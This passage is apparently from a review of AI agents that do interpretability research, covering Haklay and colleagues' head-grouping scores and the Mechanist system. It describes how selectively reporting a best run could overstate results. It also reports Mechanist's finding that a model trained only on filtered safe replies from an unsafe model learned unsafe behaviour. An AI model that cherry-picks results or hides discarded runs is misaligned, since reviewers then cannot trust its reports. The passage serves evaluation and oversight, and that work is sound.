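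The larger risk is that an agent can easily repeat a study. Haklay and colleagues ran each analysis several times and had a model sort the heads into groups. They scored the groups by swapping heads' weights, on the assumption that two heads with the same function should be interchangeable. Scores can range from −1 to 1, and higher is better. For the Mary and John circuit, the groups from the original paper scored 0.21. A simpler system, which interpreted a fixed set of results in one pass, averaged −0.08, but its best run also scored 0.21. Someone who published only that run could claim that AI had matched the experts.

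Haklay and colleagues report both the average and the best run. They also suggest using the score to choose between runs, which is reasonable if the researcher then tests the chosen run on new sentences.

### Mechanist

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious system, also called Mechanist. It proposes hypotheses about AI models using a database of 13,000 studies, runs experiments with a library of 32 methods, checks the results, and revises the hypothesis or the experiment if the results are unconvincing. Its verification step traces each number to a completed experiment and tests whether supported conclusions hold with other methods, datasets or models.

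The team had Mechanist reproduce experiments from 16 existing papers. Human experts and Claude Opus 5 scored the outcomes independently, and the team concluded that Mechanist carried out experiments more reliably than Claude Code and an earlier AI-scientist system. This is useful evidence that a library of methods and a separate checking step help an agent run a known experiment. It is weaker evidence about whether the agent can recognize a false hypothesis, since the papers already supply the hypothesis and the expected answer. Memory of the papers could also help the agent, as memory did with the Mary and John circuit.

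In its own research, Mechanist found that a model can learn unsafe behavior from text that contains only safe answers. The team trained one model to give unsafe laboratory advice, kept only its safe replies, and trained a second model on them. The second model gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of questions that combined text and images, up from 20.3% before training. A control model trained on safe replies from an ordinary model gave unsafe answers to 18.3%. The control makes the result fairly convincing, although each average comes from only three training runs.

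Mechanist keeps revising until the conclusions look reliable or its budget runs out. If it rejects nine hypotheses and the tenth passes, the tenth could be false and have passed by luck, because each new attempt is another chance for that to happen. The system's verification step doesn't automatically solve this problem. Checking the hypothesis on other models helps only if those models did not also guide the revisions.

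Software can record everything an agent tries, which gives agents one advantage over human researchers. Mechanist already stores its proposals, results and revisions in files. A reader of any agent's study can ask for that record and count the hypotheses, runs and discarded results. The person in charge can also withhold a final set of prompts from the agent and run the test on them once, after the agent has submitted its conclusion.

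For a well-known circuit, whoever runs the agent should also give it completely shuffled results. If the agent still describes the published mechanism, its description of the real results can't be evidence that the experiments found that mechanism.
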